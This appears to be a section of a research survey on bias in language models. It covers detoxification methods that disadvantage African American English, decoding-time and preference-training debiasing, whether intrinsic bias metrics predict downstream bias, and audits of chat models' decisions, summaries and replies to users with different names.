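A guide that rates harmless text as toxic steers the generator away from it. Toxicity classifiers often make this mistake with African American English (AAE) because of label bias in their training data. They also make it with text containing words like "gay" and "Muslim", which occur often in the abusive comments in that data.

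*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) compared four ways to detoxify GPT-2: PPLM, GeDi, further training on non-toxic comments, and a filter that keeps the least toxic of ten outputs. It tested them on harmless tweets in African American English, the same tweets rewritten in standard English, and tweets that mentioned minority identities. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the standard English tweets and by 4.3 on those that mentioned minorities.

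Stronger detoxification widened the gap in perplexity between AAE and standard English. GPT-2's perplexity on AAE was about three times its perplexity on standard English before detoxification, and almost 400 times at GeDi's strongest setting. The second ratio is an extreme case. The main comparison used a hundredth of GeDi's default strength, because the default made perplexity almost infinite. Some of the increase in perplexity came from training the guides on news comments and testing them on tweets, though this alone wouldn't explain why perplexity rose more for AAE tweets than for the same tweets in standard English.

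Crowdworkers also compared each method's continuations of 50 openings in each dialect with those from the original GPT-2. Every method reduced toxicity, but all of them produced continuations that strayed from the topic more often after AAE openings than after standard English ones. Raters preferred GeDi's continuations for staying on topic only half as often after AAE openings.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, found a similar pattern in a model with 1.4 billion parameters. They measured loss, the logarithm of perplexity. The original model predicted Wikipedia sentences about actresses and actors almost equally well (losses of 3.414 and 3.412). After the researchers retrained it on web text filtered by a toxicity classifier, loss rose more for actresses than for actors. Text about Hispanic Americans had been the easiest ethnic category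 to predict, and its loss rose the most.

The same classifier bias distorts measurements of how well these methods work. With the strictest filter, 30.2% of the generated texts that the classifier still flagged contained the word "gay". The classifier found toxic continuations for 22% of AAE openings and 14% of standard English ones. People who rated 100 texts for each dialect found little toxicity in either, with scores of 0.02 for AAE and 0.04 for standard English.

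Loss can also miss a great deal of bias. Welbl and colleagues prove that if a filter on finished outputs accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, it raises the loss per token by no more than

−(ln ε) / n

for a text of n tokens. Take a filter that accepts everything about men but only 1% of texts about women. If half the generator's texts were originally about women, about 1% of the accepted ones would be. Yet for texts of 100 tokens, the loss would rise by at most 4.6/100 = 0.046 per token, which is tiny beside a loss of 3.4. A large difference in loss is therefore evidence of bias, but a small one doesn't rule it out.

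Few researchers have repeated these experiments on recent generators. However, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) audited newer classifiers of the same general kind in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*. They used sentences from the web to test three guardrails, which are models that block harmful prompts and outputs.

| Guardrail | Flagged, cisgender people mentioned | Flagged, transgender people mentioned |
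|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3 | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% |

The rates are high because the sample contained only sentences that an older filter had already flagged. Two linguistics students also judged 500 sentences and would have kept 91.3% of those that a guardrail flagged. That figure probably exaggerates the error rate, since the researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed. The audit covers the classifiers and not the text of generators that rely on them, but it suggests that the problem seen in 2021 persists in newer models.

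Classifier debiasing could also be useful when a toxicity classifier guides text generation, because a fairer classifier should give fairer guidance. Welbl and colleagues draw this conclusion from their results, but neither they nor Xu and colleagues tested it.

### A judge for every word

GeDi and DExperts need the generator's token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide in full. Raheem (2026), in *Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models*, replaces the arithmetic with a chat model that reads each proposed word and rates it for fairness and fluency. A process reward model originally checked the individual steps of a solution in mathematics, and here each word counts as a step. The study compares three schemes:

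- Best-of-N has the generator propose several words, and the judge picks one.
- In the sequential scheme, the judge explains what is wrong with a word and the generator revises it.
- In the constitutional scheme, the generator checks its own word against eight written principles.

The main test had 100 English and 100 Urdu sentences, each with one word missing. Scores run from 0 to 1, with 1 meaning completely fair. Each cell gives the scores for no correction, best-of-N, sequential and constitutional, in that order.

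| Model | English | Urdu |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.522, 0.573, 0.916, 0.759 | 0.614, 0.775, 0.915, 0.771 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 0.557, 0.521, 0.920, 0.567 | 0.584, 0.604, 0.836, 0.599 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.527, 0.511, 0.865, 0.675 | 0.621, 0.625, 0.902, 0.711 |
| Qwen 2.5 (3B) | 0.532, 0.510, 0.883, 0.653 | 0.592, 0.613, 0.888, 0.704 |

The sequential scheme did best with every model in both languages. Its largest gain was 0.394, which the paper rounds to 0.40. It also kept or improved fluency, according to the judge.

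GPT-4o-mini both guided the revisions and produced these scores. It rated each word, wrote the critique, judged whether the revision was better and graded the result. Revision stopped once its fairness rating reached 0.8, so high final ratings were almost guaranteed. Even the constitutional scheme, described as a judge-free alternative, used the judge in these tests to select which revisions to keep. GPT-4o-mini was also one of the four generators, so it sometimes graded its own output. The study used no second judge or human ratings, and Raheem acknowledges both limitations.

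Filling in one word of a sentence is also very different from writing a story. In the free-text test, the models continued ten English openings for 20 words each. With GPT-4o-mini, the sequential and constitutional schemes raised the score from 0.46 to between 0.64 and 0.65. This gain is about half of what the sequential scheme achieved on single words, and somewhat less than what the constitutional scheme achieved there. The smaller models lost fluency, and Llama's fluency score with best-of-N was as low as 0.14. Interrupting a small model after every word seems to keep it from building a coherent sentence.

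One of the ten openings describes nurses looking to a new lead surgeon. GPT-4o-mini continued with "him" and got 0.30 for fairness. The sequential scheme produced "her" and got 1.00, a difference that adds 0.07 to its average over all ten. But a generator that always made surgeons women would also get a perfect score, despite replacing one bias with another. A test would have to count pronouns over many texts to detect that.

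Most words can't be biased in any obvious way, so Raheem added a gate. Before any correction, the generator outputs "yes" or "no" to indicate whether the proposed word could reinforce a stereotype, and the full scheme runs only after a "yes". The gate triggered the scheme for 13% of words with GPT-4o-mini, 6.5% with Qwen and 19.5% with Llama, but 95.5% with Gemma.

The gate doesn't always reduce the total number of calls, even when it rarely fires. With GPT-4o-mini, the ungated sequential scheme used 1.08 generator calls and 1.15 judge calls per word, or 2.23 in total. The gated version used 2.21 and 0.51, or 2.72 in total, because asking about every word added more calls than it saved. The gate makes sense for the sequential scheme only if judge calls are much more expensive than generator calls. It reduced the total for the other two schemes.

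### Updating the model in mid-story

*Preconditioned Test-Time Adaptation for Out-of-Distribution Debiasing in Narrative Generation* (Shen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) presents CAP-TTA, a method that changes the model itself while the model is writing. It is meant for prompts unlike those that developers used for debiasing. Qwen3-4B writes a story in four segments of 128 tokens, and three toxicity classifiers score the text after each one. If the average score exceeds a threshold, the program trains a small set of added parameters for ten steps on texts with low bias scores before the model writes the next segment. The program resets these parameters before the next story.

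A few training steps on a few texts can easily change a model in unintended ways. The method therefore estimates in advance how sensitive the model's output is to each added parameter, and takes smaller steps where the sensitivity is high. An update took 0.84 seconds on average, compared with more than 5 seconds for standard training procedures.

Three other classifiers scored the finished stories, which avoids the circularity of using one classifier throughout. On 300 toxic openings, CAP-TTA lowered the average bias score from 0.452 to 0.443 when it updated the model after 26% of segments, and to 0.437 when it updated after 78%. A version of the model trained to correct itself also scored 0.437, but its perplexity was 22.1, compared with 13.9 for CAP-TTA at the 78% setting.

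These reductions are very small compared with the variation between texts, which had a standard deviation of about 0.19. The paper reports a significant gain in fluency over self-correction but no significant improvement in the overall bias score. Changing the threshold gave scores of 0.456 and 0.469, both worse than no adaptation. Human raters judged 2 of 20 texts from CAP-TTA and 3 of 20 from the original model to be biased.

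The study gives a reason to worry about models that developers have debiased in advance. On ordinary story prompts, a debiased version of DeepSeek-R1-8B scored slightly better than the original (0.389 against 0.395). On the toxic openings it scored worse (0.471 against 0.454). But the researchers chose these openings for their toxicity, so the comparison doesn't show whether the debiased model did worse because the prompts were unfamiliar or because they were offensive. The scores also measure how biased or toxic each story is, not whether stories about different groups differ.

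### Training on whole responses

Preference training doesn't intervene while the model writes, but it is the usual alternative to methods that do. Guided decoding rates each token as it comes up. Preference training compares complete responses and changes the model's parameters, so the generator needs no guide afterwards. In direct preference optimization (DPO), each training example consists of a prompt x, a preferred response y₊ and a rejected one y₋. *BiasGuard* (2025) gives the quantity that training minimises as

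L = −log σ( β log [π(y₊ | x) / π₀(y₊ | x)] − β log [π(y₋ | x) / π₀(y₋ | x)] )

Here π is the model being trained, π₀ is a copy of it from before training, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and β controls how much the model may differ from the copy. At first the two models are identical and L is 0.693. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected response, L falls to 0.626.

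Preference training applies one judgement to every token in a response, because the response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If a rater prefers a biography of Anna that covers her research to one that dwells on her children, training favours the whole first text over the whole second. Preference training can therefore address omissions and tone, which a guide may not detect in any single word. But each comparison covers responses to a single prompt, so a biography of Anna and one of Thomas can both be good and still differ in ways that no rater had a chance to compare.

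Raters' preferences can also be biased. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models, which stand in for human raters during training. On average, the models picked the response marked as better in the dataset 4 percentage points less often when a program had translated the text into AAE. All 17 also gave higher scores to standard English responses, even when the prompt was in AAE. Results on dialect text written by people were mixed, so awkward translations may explain part of the preference. Still, such a reward model would give a chat model higher rewards during training for answering in standard English, much as a biased guide steers GPT-2 away from AAE.

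Preference training can reduce bias when a model chooses an answer. *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (2025) trained three models on 8,000 dialogues, each with a less biased and a more biased response. All three models became less biased in question answering.

Results for free text are weaker. *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning* (2026) had models write stories about a day in the life of people in various occupations. None of the methods tested, including DPO, clearly controlled the balance of women and men. The paper suggests that associations between gender and jobs become harder to override as texts get longer. That is plausible, but the weaker results could also arise because gender was often implicit in the stories, whereas the prompt in the simpler task asked for it directly.

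Ordinary preference training, which doesn't target bias specifically, doesn't reliably remove it either. In the OLMo 3 stories that Gadhia and colleagues studied, occupational stereotypes remained after DPO, although more of the workers were women than in the pretrained model's stories.

Tests of the model's associations help explain why so much bias remains. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, gave Llama 3 8B the same message in African American English and in standard English and compared the probabilities it assigned to words describing the writer. Three kinds of preference training barely changed this covert bias but had more effect when the prompt named a race. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) likewise found that more training steps reduced explicit bias in two small Llama models, to nearly zero in the larger one, while implicit bias stayed about the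 same.

Implicit bias can even increase. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) had Llama 3 70B match "black" and "white" with negative and positive words. The pretrained model matched "black" with the negative words 64.1% of the time and the post-trained model 91.4%, although explicit bias had fallen from 49.6% to 8.1%. When the prompts included racial names, the post-trained model's rate was only 38.5%, so the increase may depend partly on "black" and "white" also being colours. None of these three studies measured free text, but implicit associations are more likely than explicit bias to affect a story, because stories seldom state a prejudice outright.

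### Access, cost and unfamiliar prompts

A company that can only access another company's chat model through a text interface can't use most of these methods, but it can still use the sequential scheme and output filters. Developers with access to the model's parameters have more choice. However, some versions of preference training designed for fairness need labels for each group or hand-picked examples, which *C2PO* (2025) describes as expensive.

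| Method | Access needed | Extra cost | Fluency | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeDi, DExperts | Token probabilities | One or two more models; DExperts doubled GPT-2 Large's time and used 2.6 times the memory | Perplexity rose from 25 to 60 with GeDi and 32 with DExperts | GeDi lost more quality on AAE |
| UDDIA | Parameters | 14 times as long per token | Human ratings fell slightly | Kept its low perplexity on toxic openings |
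| Sequential scheme | Text interface | About 2.2 calls per word | Good with GPT-4o-mini, poor with small models | Only ten openings tested |
| CAP-TTA | Parameters | About 50% more time | Close to the original model's | Tiny gain on toxic openings |
| Preference training | Parameters and preference data | A training run, then none | Less varied text | Sensitive to differences from the training data |

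The last row draws on two reviews of earlier work. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) summarises several studies in which preference training made models' output less varied. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) warns that DPO may generalise poorly when the preference data differ from what the model would write. One exception to the loss of variety is that OLMo 3's stories about men became more varied after post-training, perhaps because the pretrained model received a different prompt.

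Settings that suit one generator may not suit another. *UniDetox* (2025) applied DExperts and similar methods to three models with about 7 billion parameters, and the methods' success varied considerably between models.

The rows come from different tests, so they don't rank the methods. Yang and colleagues compared several of them on the same openings, but only with GPT-2, and they included neither preference training nor a chat model as judge.

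## Whether fairness in one task predicts fairness in another

Developers can't test a chat model on everything its users will ask for, so they have to judge its fairness from a few test results. A lower stereotype score for a debiased GPT-2, for example, matters mainly if it means the model's stories and replies are fairer too. Some researchers check this by comparing bias scores across many models. Others debias a model, train it for a new task and measure how much of the improvement remains.

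### Word vectors and the classifiers built on them

Lum and colleagues trace the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic metrics to *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, which studied word vectors. Researchers usually measured bias in these vectors with the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), from which the sentence test SEAT derives. WEAT checks whether one set of words X (say, about careers) is closer than another set Y (about family) to male words A rather than female words B. For a single word w,

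s(w) = average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B

where the cosine is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The bias score is

(average s over X − average s over Y) / standard deviation of s over both sets

If "salary" has an average cosine of 0.4 with the male words and 0.3 with the female words, its s is 0.1. If "wedding" has averages of 0.2 and 0.4, its s is −0.2. The difference of 0.3 means the career word is closer to the male words.

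At least 34 conference papers from 2020 onwards used WEAT or SEAT, but nobody had confirmed that a better score on these tests led to fairer applications. The study tested this with word vectors from two programs, word2vec and fastText. The researchers made the vectors more or less biased, either by removing some sentences from the training text or by moving pairs such as "she" and "housekeeper" closer together or further apart after training. They then used each version to train models, hundreds in total, for three tasks: working out who an English pronoun refers to, detecting hate speech in English, and detecting hate speech in Spanish.

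The pronoun task used WinoBias, a set of sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", each paired with a version that uses "she". The pronoun refers to the physician in both versions, and a biased system makes more mistakes with "she".

On this task, WEAT had a moderate positive correlation with bias for word2vec and none for fastText. On English hate speech, its correlation with the gap in recall (the share of hateful tweets that a system finds) was moderately positive when the researchers edited finished vectors and moderately negative when they edited the training text. In Spanish, gender bias showed no positive correlation. Bias against migrants showed one only in a single narrow combination, and it was probably noise.

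All three tasks are understanding tasks, so a poor match between a test on vectors and a generator's stories is weak evidence that generation causes the mismatch.

### Nineteen language models

In *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022), Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues compared both kinds of task using 19 models, including versions of BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. Their two main intrinsic metrics were CEAT, a version of WEAT for vectors that depend on context, and ILPS, which measures how much naming a group raises the probability of a word such as "happy" in "The woman is ___".

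For classification, the researchers trained each model to detect toxic comments or hate speech and counted how often it wrongly flagged text that mentioned each group. For generation, the models continued the openings of Wikipedia text, and classifiers rated the toxicity and sentiment of what they wrote. Seven models were unsuited to generation, which left 12. Each bias score is the variance between groups, so it is zero if a model treats all groups alike. The table shows how these scores correlated across models, with CEAT first and ILPS second.

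| Task | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification: toxic comments | −0.12, 0.26 | −0.06, −0.37 | 0.28, −0.37 |
| Classification: hate speech | −0.12, 0.10 | −0.05, 0.73 | 0.23, −0.38 |
| Generation: toxicity | 0.21, −0.28 | 0.41, −0.34 | 0.19, −0.53 |
| Generation: sentiment | −0.03, 0.54 | 0.67, 0.30 | −0.42, −0.58 |

The average correlation is 0.01 for both the classification rows and the generation rows, so the intrinsic metrics were equally poor predictors of both. Individual correlations are weak evidence, because with 12 models a correlation has to exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

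Cao and colleagues also compared StereoSet scores with stereotyping in the generated text. The correlations were −0.32 for gender, −0.18 for race and 0.10 for religion, none significant. They rated the text with a classifier trained partly on StereoSet, which should have made the two scores more likely to agree.

### Whether the tests measured the same bias

A low correlation is unsurprising if two tests measure different things. CEAT normally uses pleasant and unpleasant words, which have more to do with sentiment than with toxicity. When Cao and colleagues replaced them with 20 toxic and 20 non-toxic words, the correlation with gender bias in the toxicity of generated text rose from 0.21 to 0.91. The correlation rose less for classification, from −0.12 to 0.04 for toxic comments and to 0.17 for hate speech. The same change lowered the correlation with the sentiment of generated text from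 −0.03 to −0.46. Because 0.91 is the highest of 12 correlations, it probably overstates the benefit, but it shows that an intrinsic score can sometimes track bias in the text models write.

The choice of test sentences also affects how closely two bias metrics correlate. In *Choose Your Lenses*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) built on an earlier experiment with occupation classifiers trained on different versions of the biographies. Its intrinsic metric was how easily a separate program could extract gender from a model's vectors, and its extrinsic metric was whether a predicted occupation was equally reliable for women and men. With both metrics computed on the biographies, r² was 0.567, so one score accounted for 57% of the variation in the other. When Orgad and Belinkov computed the intrinsic metric on WinoBias sentences instead, r² fell to 0.025.

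Even on a single task, a classifier's bias score can change with the composition of the test set. Precision is the share of people labelled "surgeon" who are surgeons. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 70% of surgeons of either gender and mislabels 1% of everyone else as surgeons. If 10 of 1,000 women and 50 of 1,000 men in the test set are surgeons, precision is 41% for women and 79% for men. With 30 surgeons in each group, precision is 68% for both, although the classifier hasn't changed. In Orgad and Belinkov's test of a real classifier, the correlation between an occupation's gap in precision and its share of women was 0.71 on the original test set. On versions with equal numbers of women and men in each occupation, it was −0.80 or −0.89. The corresponding correlation for true-positive rates hardly changed.

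*Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (Katô and Miyao, 2024) repeated the English part of the original word-vector study with better-matched measures. Katô and Miyao pointed out that one of the original study's WEAT tests concerned mathematics and the arts, whereas WinoBias concerns occupations. They took their WEAT words from the application's test data and made 45 versions of the vectors for each setting.

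| Bias in the application | WEAT with standard word lists | WEAT with matched words |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns (WinoBias) | −0.22 to 0.11 | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Hate speech, gender | −0.25 to 0.24 | −0.14 to 0.33 |
| Hate speech, race | −0.17 to 0.08 | −0.23 to 0.24 |

Matching the words gave strong correlations for pronouns but didn't help with hate speech. Katô and Miyao suggest that the pronoun task, like WEAT, mostly depends on how closely an occupation is linked to "he" or "she". Hate speech depends less on single words, since a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hateful.

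However, when they used the matched lists, they also used the matched words to make the vectors more or less biased. Moving "physician" towards or away from "she" directly changes both WEAT and the WinoBias result, so some of the strong correlation may come from how they made the vectors. They also warn against replacing the application test with WEAT, because there was still a gap of about 0.1 in F1 (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) when the WEAT score was 0.

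Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, found that many intrinsic metrics were also incompatible with each other, and that results depended heavily on the sentence templates, the word lists and the method of extracting vectors. They recommend measuring bias in the downstream task.

The case for intrinsic metrics is thus that they can work if they match the task closely. But to choose a matching metric, a developer has to know the task and have suitable data, and with those could often test the task itself. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* similarly argues that looking for a setting in which WEAT works may be no easier than testing the application. Choosing a matching metric is harder for a chat model, because its developer doesn't know in advance what people will ask it to write.

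### Short tests and long texts

Lum and colleagues tried to match the measures while changing the task. They gave seven models, three sizes of Llama 2 and four of Flan-PaLM, short tests of gender and occupation, and also had them write bedtime stories, product-user descriptions and exercises for English learners. The same 40 occupations and the same formulas applied throughout. With p(m) and p(f) as the shares of texts about men and women for an occupation, two of the bias scores are

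neutrality = average of |p(m) − p(f)|

skew = average of (p(m) − p(f))

If a model makes 90% of carpenters and 10% of nurses men, its neutrality score is 0.8, far from the ideal of 0, but its skew is 0. A third score, for stereotypes, compares the typical and untypical genders for each occupation instead of men and women, and would also be 0.8 here.

Of the three Llama 2 models, the one with 13 billion parameters was the least biased on every short test. In the long texts, it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons (neutrality in the English exercises and skew in the bedtime stories). Picking a model at random would find the least biased one in three of nine on average. The results for Flan-PaLM were similar.

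Fairness in one writing task also didn't reliably predict fairness in another. A model that wrote balanced bedtime stories did not necessarily write balanced user descriptions. The problem therefore goes beyond short tests being a poor substitute for long ones.

Three or four models per family are very few for judging a ranking. Sampling also adds noise. The researchers used exact probabilities in the short tests but generated only 30 texts per occupation with Llama 2. With 30 texts, a model that chose men and women equally often would still get a neutrality score of about 0.14 by chance.

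In the version they published in 2025, Lum and colleagues conclude that there may not yet be evidence to justify using standard benchmarks as proxies for real-world bias. Giskard, a company that tests AI systems, makes a similar criticism of StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. It uses its StereoTales dataset to look for stereotypes in open-ended stories, which may contain associations that a model wouldn't endorse if asked directly.

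### What correlations can't show about a method

A buyer choosing between models can use a correlation across models to judge whether a quick test can replace a slower one, but a developer can't use it to judge whether a debiasing method works. Suppose three models have gender gaps of 10, 20 and 30 points as classifiers and gaps of 30, 10 and 20 points in their stories. The correlation is −0.5, so the classifier gap predicts the story gap poorly. A method that halved every gap would succeed on both tasks but leave the correlation at −0.5.

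A debiasing method can also fail on generation when the correlation is perfect. Suppose the gaps in classification and in the stories are both 10, 20 and 30 points, so the correlation is 1. If a method halves the classification gaps but leaves the stories unchanged, the correlation is still 1. To find out whether a method works on a generator, researchers have to apply it to that generator and compare the text before and after. Cao and colleagues and Lum and colleagues compared models that they had not debiased, so their results can't show whether a method works on generators.

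Noise can also hide a real relationship. If the reliability of a test is the correlation between two runs of it under equivalent conditions, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

If two tests each have a reliability of 0.5, and the biases they measure have a true correlation of 0.8, their scores would have a correlation of only 0.4. Intrinsic scores can change a great deal with the choice of template, so some of the low correlations probably reflect unreliable tests rather than unrelated biases.

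The original word-vector study is more informative about methods because its researchers changed the bias themselves. Two ways of lowering WEAT scores didn't reliably make classifiers fairer in that study, but this result doesn't show that those methods, or any others, would fail on a generator.

### Debiasing before training for a task

The two best-known studies of model transfer seem to disagree. Both used RoBERTa, which fills gaps in text as BERT does.

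Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2021), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, trained the model twice. They first trained it on one task with debiasing, then replaced the output layer and trained it on another dataset without debiasing. To keep a hate-speech detector from reacting to the mere mention of a group, they minimised

L + α Σ φ(w, x)²

in the first stage. L is the ordinary error, α sets the strength of the penalty, and φ(w, x) is the change in the prediction when a group word w is deleted from the text x. If deleting "Muslim" from "I am a Muslim" lowers the score for hate from 0.9 to 0.1, the penalty is 0.64α.

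The bias score in the table adds up how far each group's false-positive rate is from the overall rate, measured on 77,000 template sentences. A lower score means less bias. The posts came from the social network Gab and from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum.

| First stage → final task | No first stage | First stage without debiasing | First stage with debiasing | Debiasing on the final task itself |
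|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of Gab → other half | 21.5 | 17.7 | 10.0 | 4.8 |
| Stormfront → Gab | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 | 4.2 |
| Gab → Stormfront | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 3.8 |

The debiasing clearly carried over between two halves of the same dataset. Between different datasets, most of the improvement came from the extra training on hate speech. On Gab, for example, that training alone lowered the score by 6.0 points, and debiasing lowered it by only another 1.8, which is less than the variation between runs. Debiasing the final task directly worked much better in all three cases.

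Detecting toxic tweets was an exception. Debiasing on an earlier dataset raised accuracy on harmless tweets in African American English from 78.8% to 81.2%, while debiasing on the final dataset slightly lowered it.

Debiasing transferred less well between two different kinds of task. A model trained first on an occupation task and then on a pronoun task had a gap of 9.3 points between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped WinoBias sentences when the first stage included debiasing, and 10.5 when it didn't. Without any first stage, the gap was 8.0. Debiasing narrowed the gap, but not enough to offset the bias added by the occupation task. Models trained to correct several biases at once were also unreliable, and one combination produced an unusable pronoun system in five of six runs.

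Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, changed RoBERTa before training it on any task. They added random noise to its word vectors, replaced the whole model with an untrained copy, or applied SentenceDebias, which subtracts gender directions, at up to 50 times its normal strength. They then trained occupation classifiers on biographies and toxicity classifiers on Wikipedia comments.

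SentenceDebias reduced the model's association between pronouns and occupations as intended, but the finished classifiers hardly changed. They were still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography used "he" as one whose biography used "she". Even with SentenceDebias at 50 times its normal strength, the biases across occupations had a correlation of 0.96 with the biases without it. The correlation was 0.93 for a model with no pretraining, so most of this bias must have come from learning the task.

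Before any intervention, RoBERTa's original associations correlated with the bias of the finished classifiers, at 0.43 for occupations and 0.59 for toxicity. Steed and colleagues found that the task training data explained most of this correlation. Biographies and pretraining text both describe more female nurses than male ones, so a model can learn the same association from each. A correlation between two bias scores therefore doesn't mean that reducing one will reduce the other.

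The same caution applies to the paper's own finding about the task data. The share of women in an occupation predicted the classifier's bias well, but giving each occupation equal numbers of women and men in the training data barely changed that bias. The share of women is probably a proxy for other differences in how people write about each job.

Pretraining also affected bias in the toxicity task. Steed and colleagues removed every comment that mentioned particular identities from the task's training data. The pretrained model's biases stayed almost the same (a correlation of 0.93 with the original ones), while those of a model without pretraining no longer resembled the originals (0.09). If people often use "gay" as an insult on the web, RoBERTa can learn that association in pretraining and keep it even when the task's training data never mentions the word.

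### Why the two studies differ

Jin and colleagues debiased the model while it was learning to make a decision, and most of their final tasks required a similar decision about similar text. SentenceDebias changes general associations before the model has learned any task, and the model can then relearn the old associations from the task data. Steed and colleagues see the two sets of results as compatible, since in both studies later training could overwrite some of the bias from pretraining. They compared their debiased models mainly with an ordinary RoBERTa. Jin and colleagues did the same when they reported success, although much of that success came from the additional training.

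The practical advice for classifiers is therefore to debias as close to the final task as possible, and to treat earlier debiasing as a weaker alternative that takes less work. Jin and colleagues describe their own method, which spares later developers from collecting group labels, as this kind of alternative.

Neither study had a model generate text, and the advice may not suit chat models. As Lum and colleagues note, people now often give a model instructions or examples in the prompt instead of training it on their own dataset. In that case, no later training can restore the associations that an edit removed, so debiasing the general model could be more worthwhile than it was for RoBERTa. But a company that only writes prompts also can't use task training to correct the bias that remains.

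## Audits of chat models that both make decisions and write

When a classifier and a generator differ in bias, the cause may be the task or the model. An audit of a chat model can separate these causes, because the same model can decide on a loan, summarise the application and write a story about the applicant. The audits so far don't show that free text is generally more biased than decisions, even though it leaves a model more room to go wrong.

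### Decisions and summaries from the same model

Huijzer and Chen made the most direct comparison, in collaboration with the Dutch government agency for employment and social security. They started with 70 requests, such as applications for a mortgage, parole or a scholarship, each with arguments for and against. They varied the applicant's age (25, 45 or 65), gender and background (Dutch, Turkish, Moroccan, European American, African American or Mexican). One version of each request stated the gender and background, and four others only implied them through a name. Using English and Dutch versions and several sets of instructions, they produced 151,200 decision prompts and 176,400 summary prompts.

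To score each summary, the researchers used a script to mask the words that revealed the applicant's demographics, then ran the yes-or-no decision again on the masked text. This put decisions and summaries on the same scale. If a model had left out the best arguments for one group, "Yes" would become less likely for that group's summaries. The table gives regression coefficients for the versions that stated gender and background, with the decision first and the summary second. Zero means no difference, and 0.4 means the odds of "Yes" are about 1.5 times as high.

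| Comparison | GPT-3.5, English | GPT-3.5, Dutch | GPT-4o, English | GPT-4o, Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American against European American | 0.157, 0.060 | 0.380, 0.001 | 0.327, −0.001 | 0.407, 0.074 |
| Women against men | 0.194, 0.015 | 0.274, 0.005 | 0.107, −0.003 | 0.094, 0.017 |
| Aged 25 against aged 65 | 0.186, 0.081 | 0.151, 0.028 | 0.235, 0.011 | 0.229, 0.004 |

The decisions favoured women, younger people and African Americans, which agrees with Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests, where they edited models' internal directions for race and gender. However, GPT-3.5 was less likely to approve Turkish applicants than European American ones. Only one of the 64 coefficients for summaries was statistically significant, for 25-year-olds with GPT-3.5 in English, and about three would be expected by chance.

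Averaged over all 70 requests, the largest gaps in the decisions were only 1 to 6 percentage points, because the models decided many requests with near certainty. The gaps were much larger for borderline requests. In Dutch, GPT-4o was 19 points more likely to approve an African American than a European American on these requests, although there were only 10 of them.

The summaries may look fairer than they were, because the masking would hide it if a model mentioned applicants' backgrounds more often for Moroccans than for Europeans. However, the length and sentiment of the summaries also hardly differed between groups. The result is good evidence that free text can be less biased than decisions by the same model. Its more important limit is that it doesn't cover open-ended writing, such as stories, where the model has no source text to follow.

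Huijzer and Chen also tried adding instructions to the prompt, such as rules about equal treatment, a reminder of what was at stake for the applicant, or the role of an unbiased expert. On average, these narrowed the gap between the most and least favoured groups by 14.6% when the request stated the demographics and by 8.9% when it only implied them. The best instruction combined rules, a role and step-by-step guidance, and narrowed the gap by about 27%, so a 10-point gap would still be about 7 points. The researchers didn't report the effect on summaries because these showed so little bias to begin with. The study therefore doesn't show whether such instructions also work on free text.

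### Replies to users with different names

An OpenAI study found more harmful stereotyping in open-ended writing than in other tasks. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) tested how ChatGPT treats its own users, whereas most audits test how a model treats people it is judging. ChatGPT can remember a user's name, so the researchers replayed the first message of real chats with different names attached and compared the replies. They covered six models and 66 common tasks, using millions of chats. To protect privacy, they had GPT-4o read the replies and rate whether the differences reinforced a harmful stereotype, such as advising Mary to become a nurse and John a doctor.

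Replies also vary by chance, so a pair might reverse the stereotype, with Mary getting the doctor and John the nurse. The researchers therefore subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes from the rate of ordinary ones. If 12 of 1,000 pairs fitted a stereotype and 9 reversed it, the net rate would be 0.3%. For gender, the measured net rate was below 0.1% on random English prompts. Rates were highest in story writing, where GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2%. The other models stayed below 1% on every task. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) reports that open-ended tasks with longer replies were more likely to produce a stereotype.

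These rates can't be compared directly with the coefficients for decisions, because the rates count stereotypes that a judge can see in a pair of replies, while the coefficients measure shifts in probability that no single reply would reveal. But both studies fit the idea that bias depends on how much the prompt leaves open. A borderline application could be decided either way, and a request for a story leaves nearly everything to the model, whereas a summary has to follow its source.

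Some of the differences were not clearly harmful. Users with female names got slightly friendlier and simpler language on average, and more stories with female heroes, which some of them may prefer. The accuracy and clarity of replies did not differ significantly by gender or race. GPT-4o's ratings of gender stereotypes matched those of human raters more than 90% of the time, but agreement was lower for race, so the low rates for racial stereotypes are less certain.

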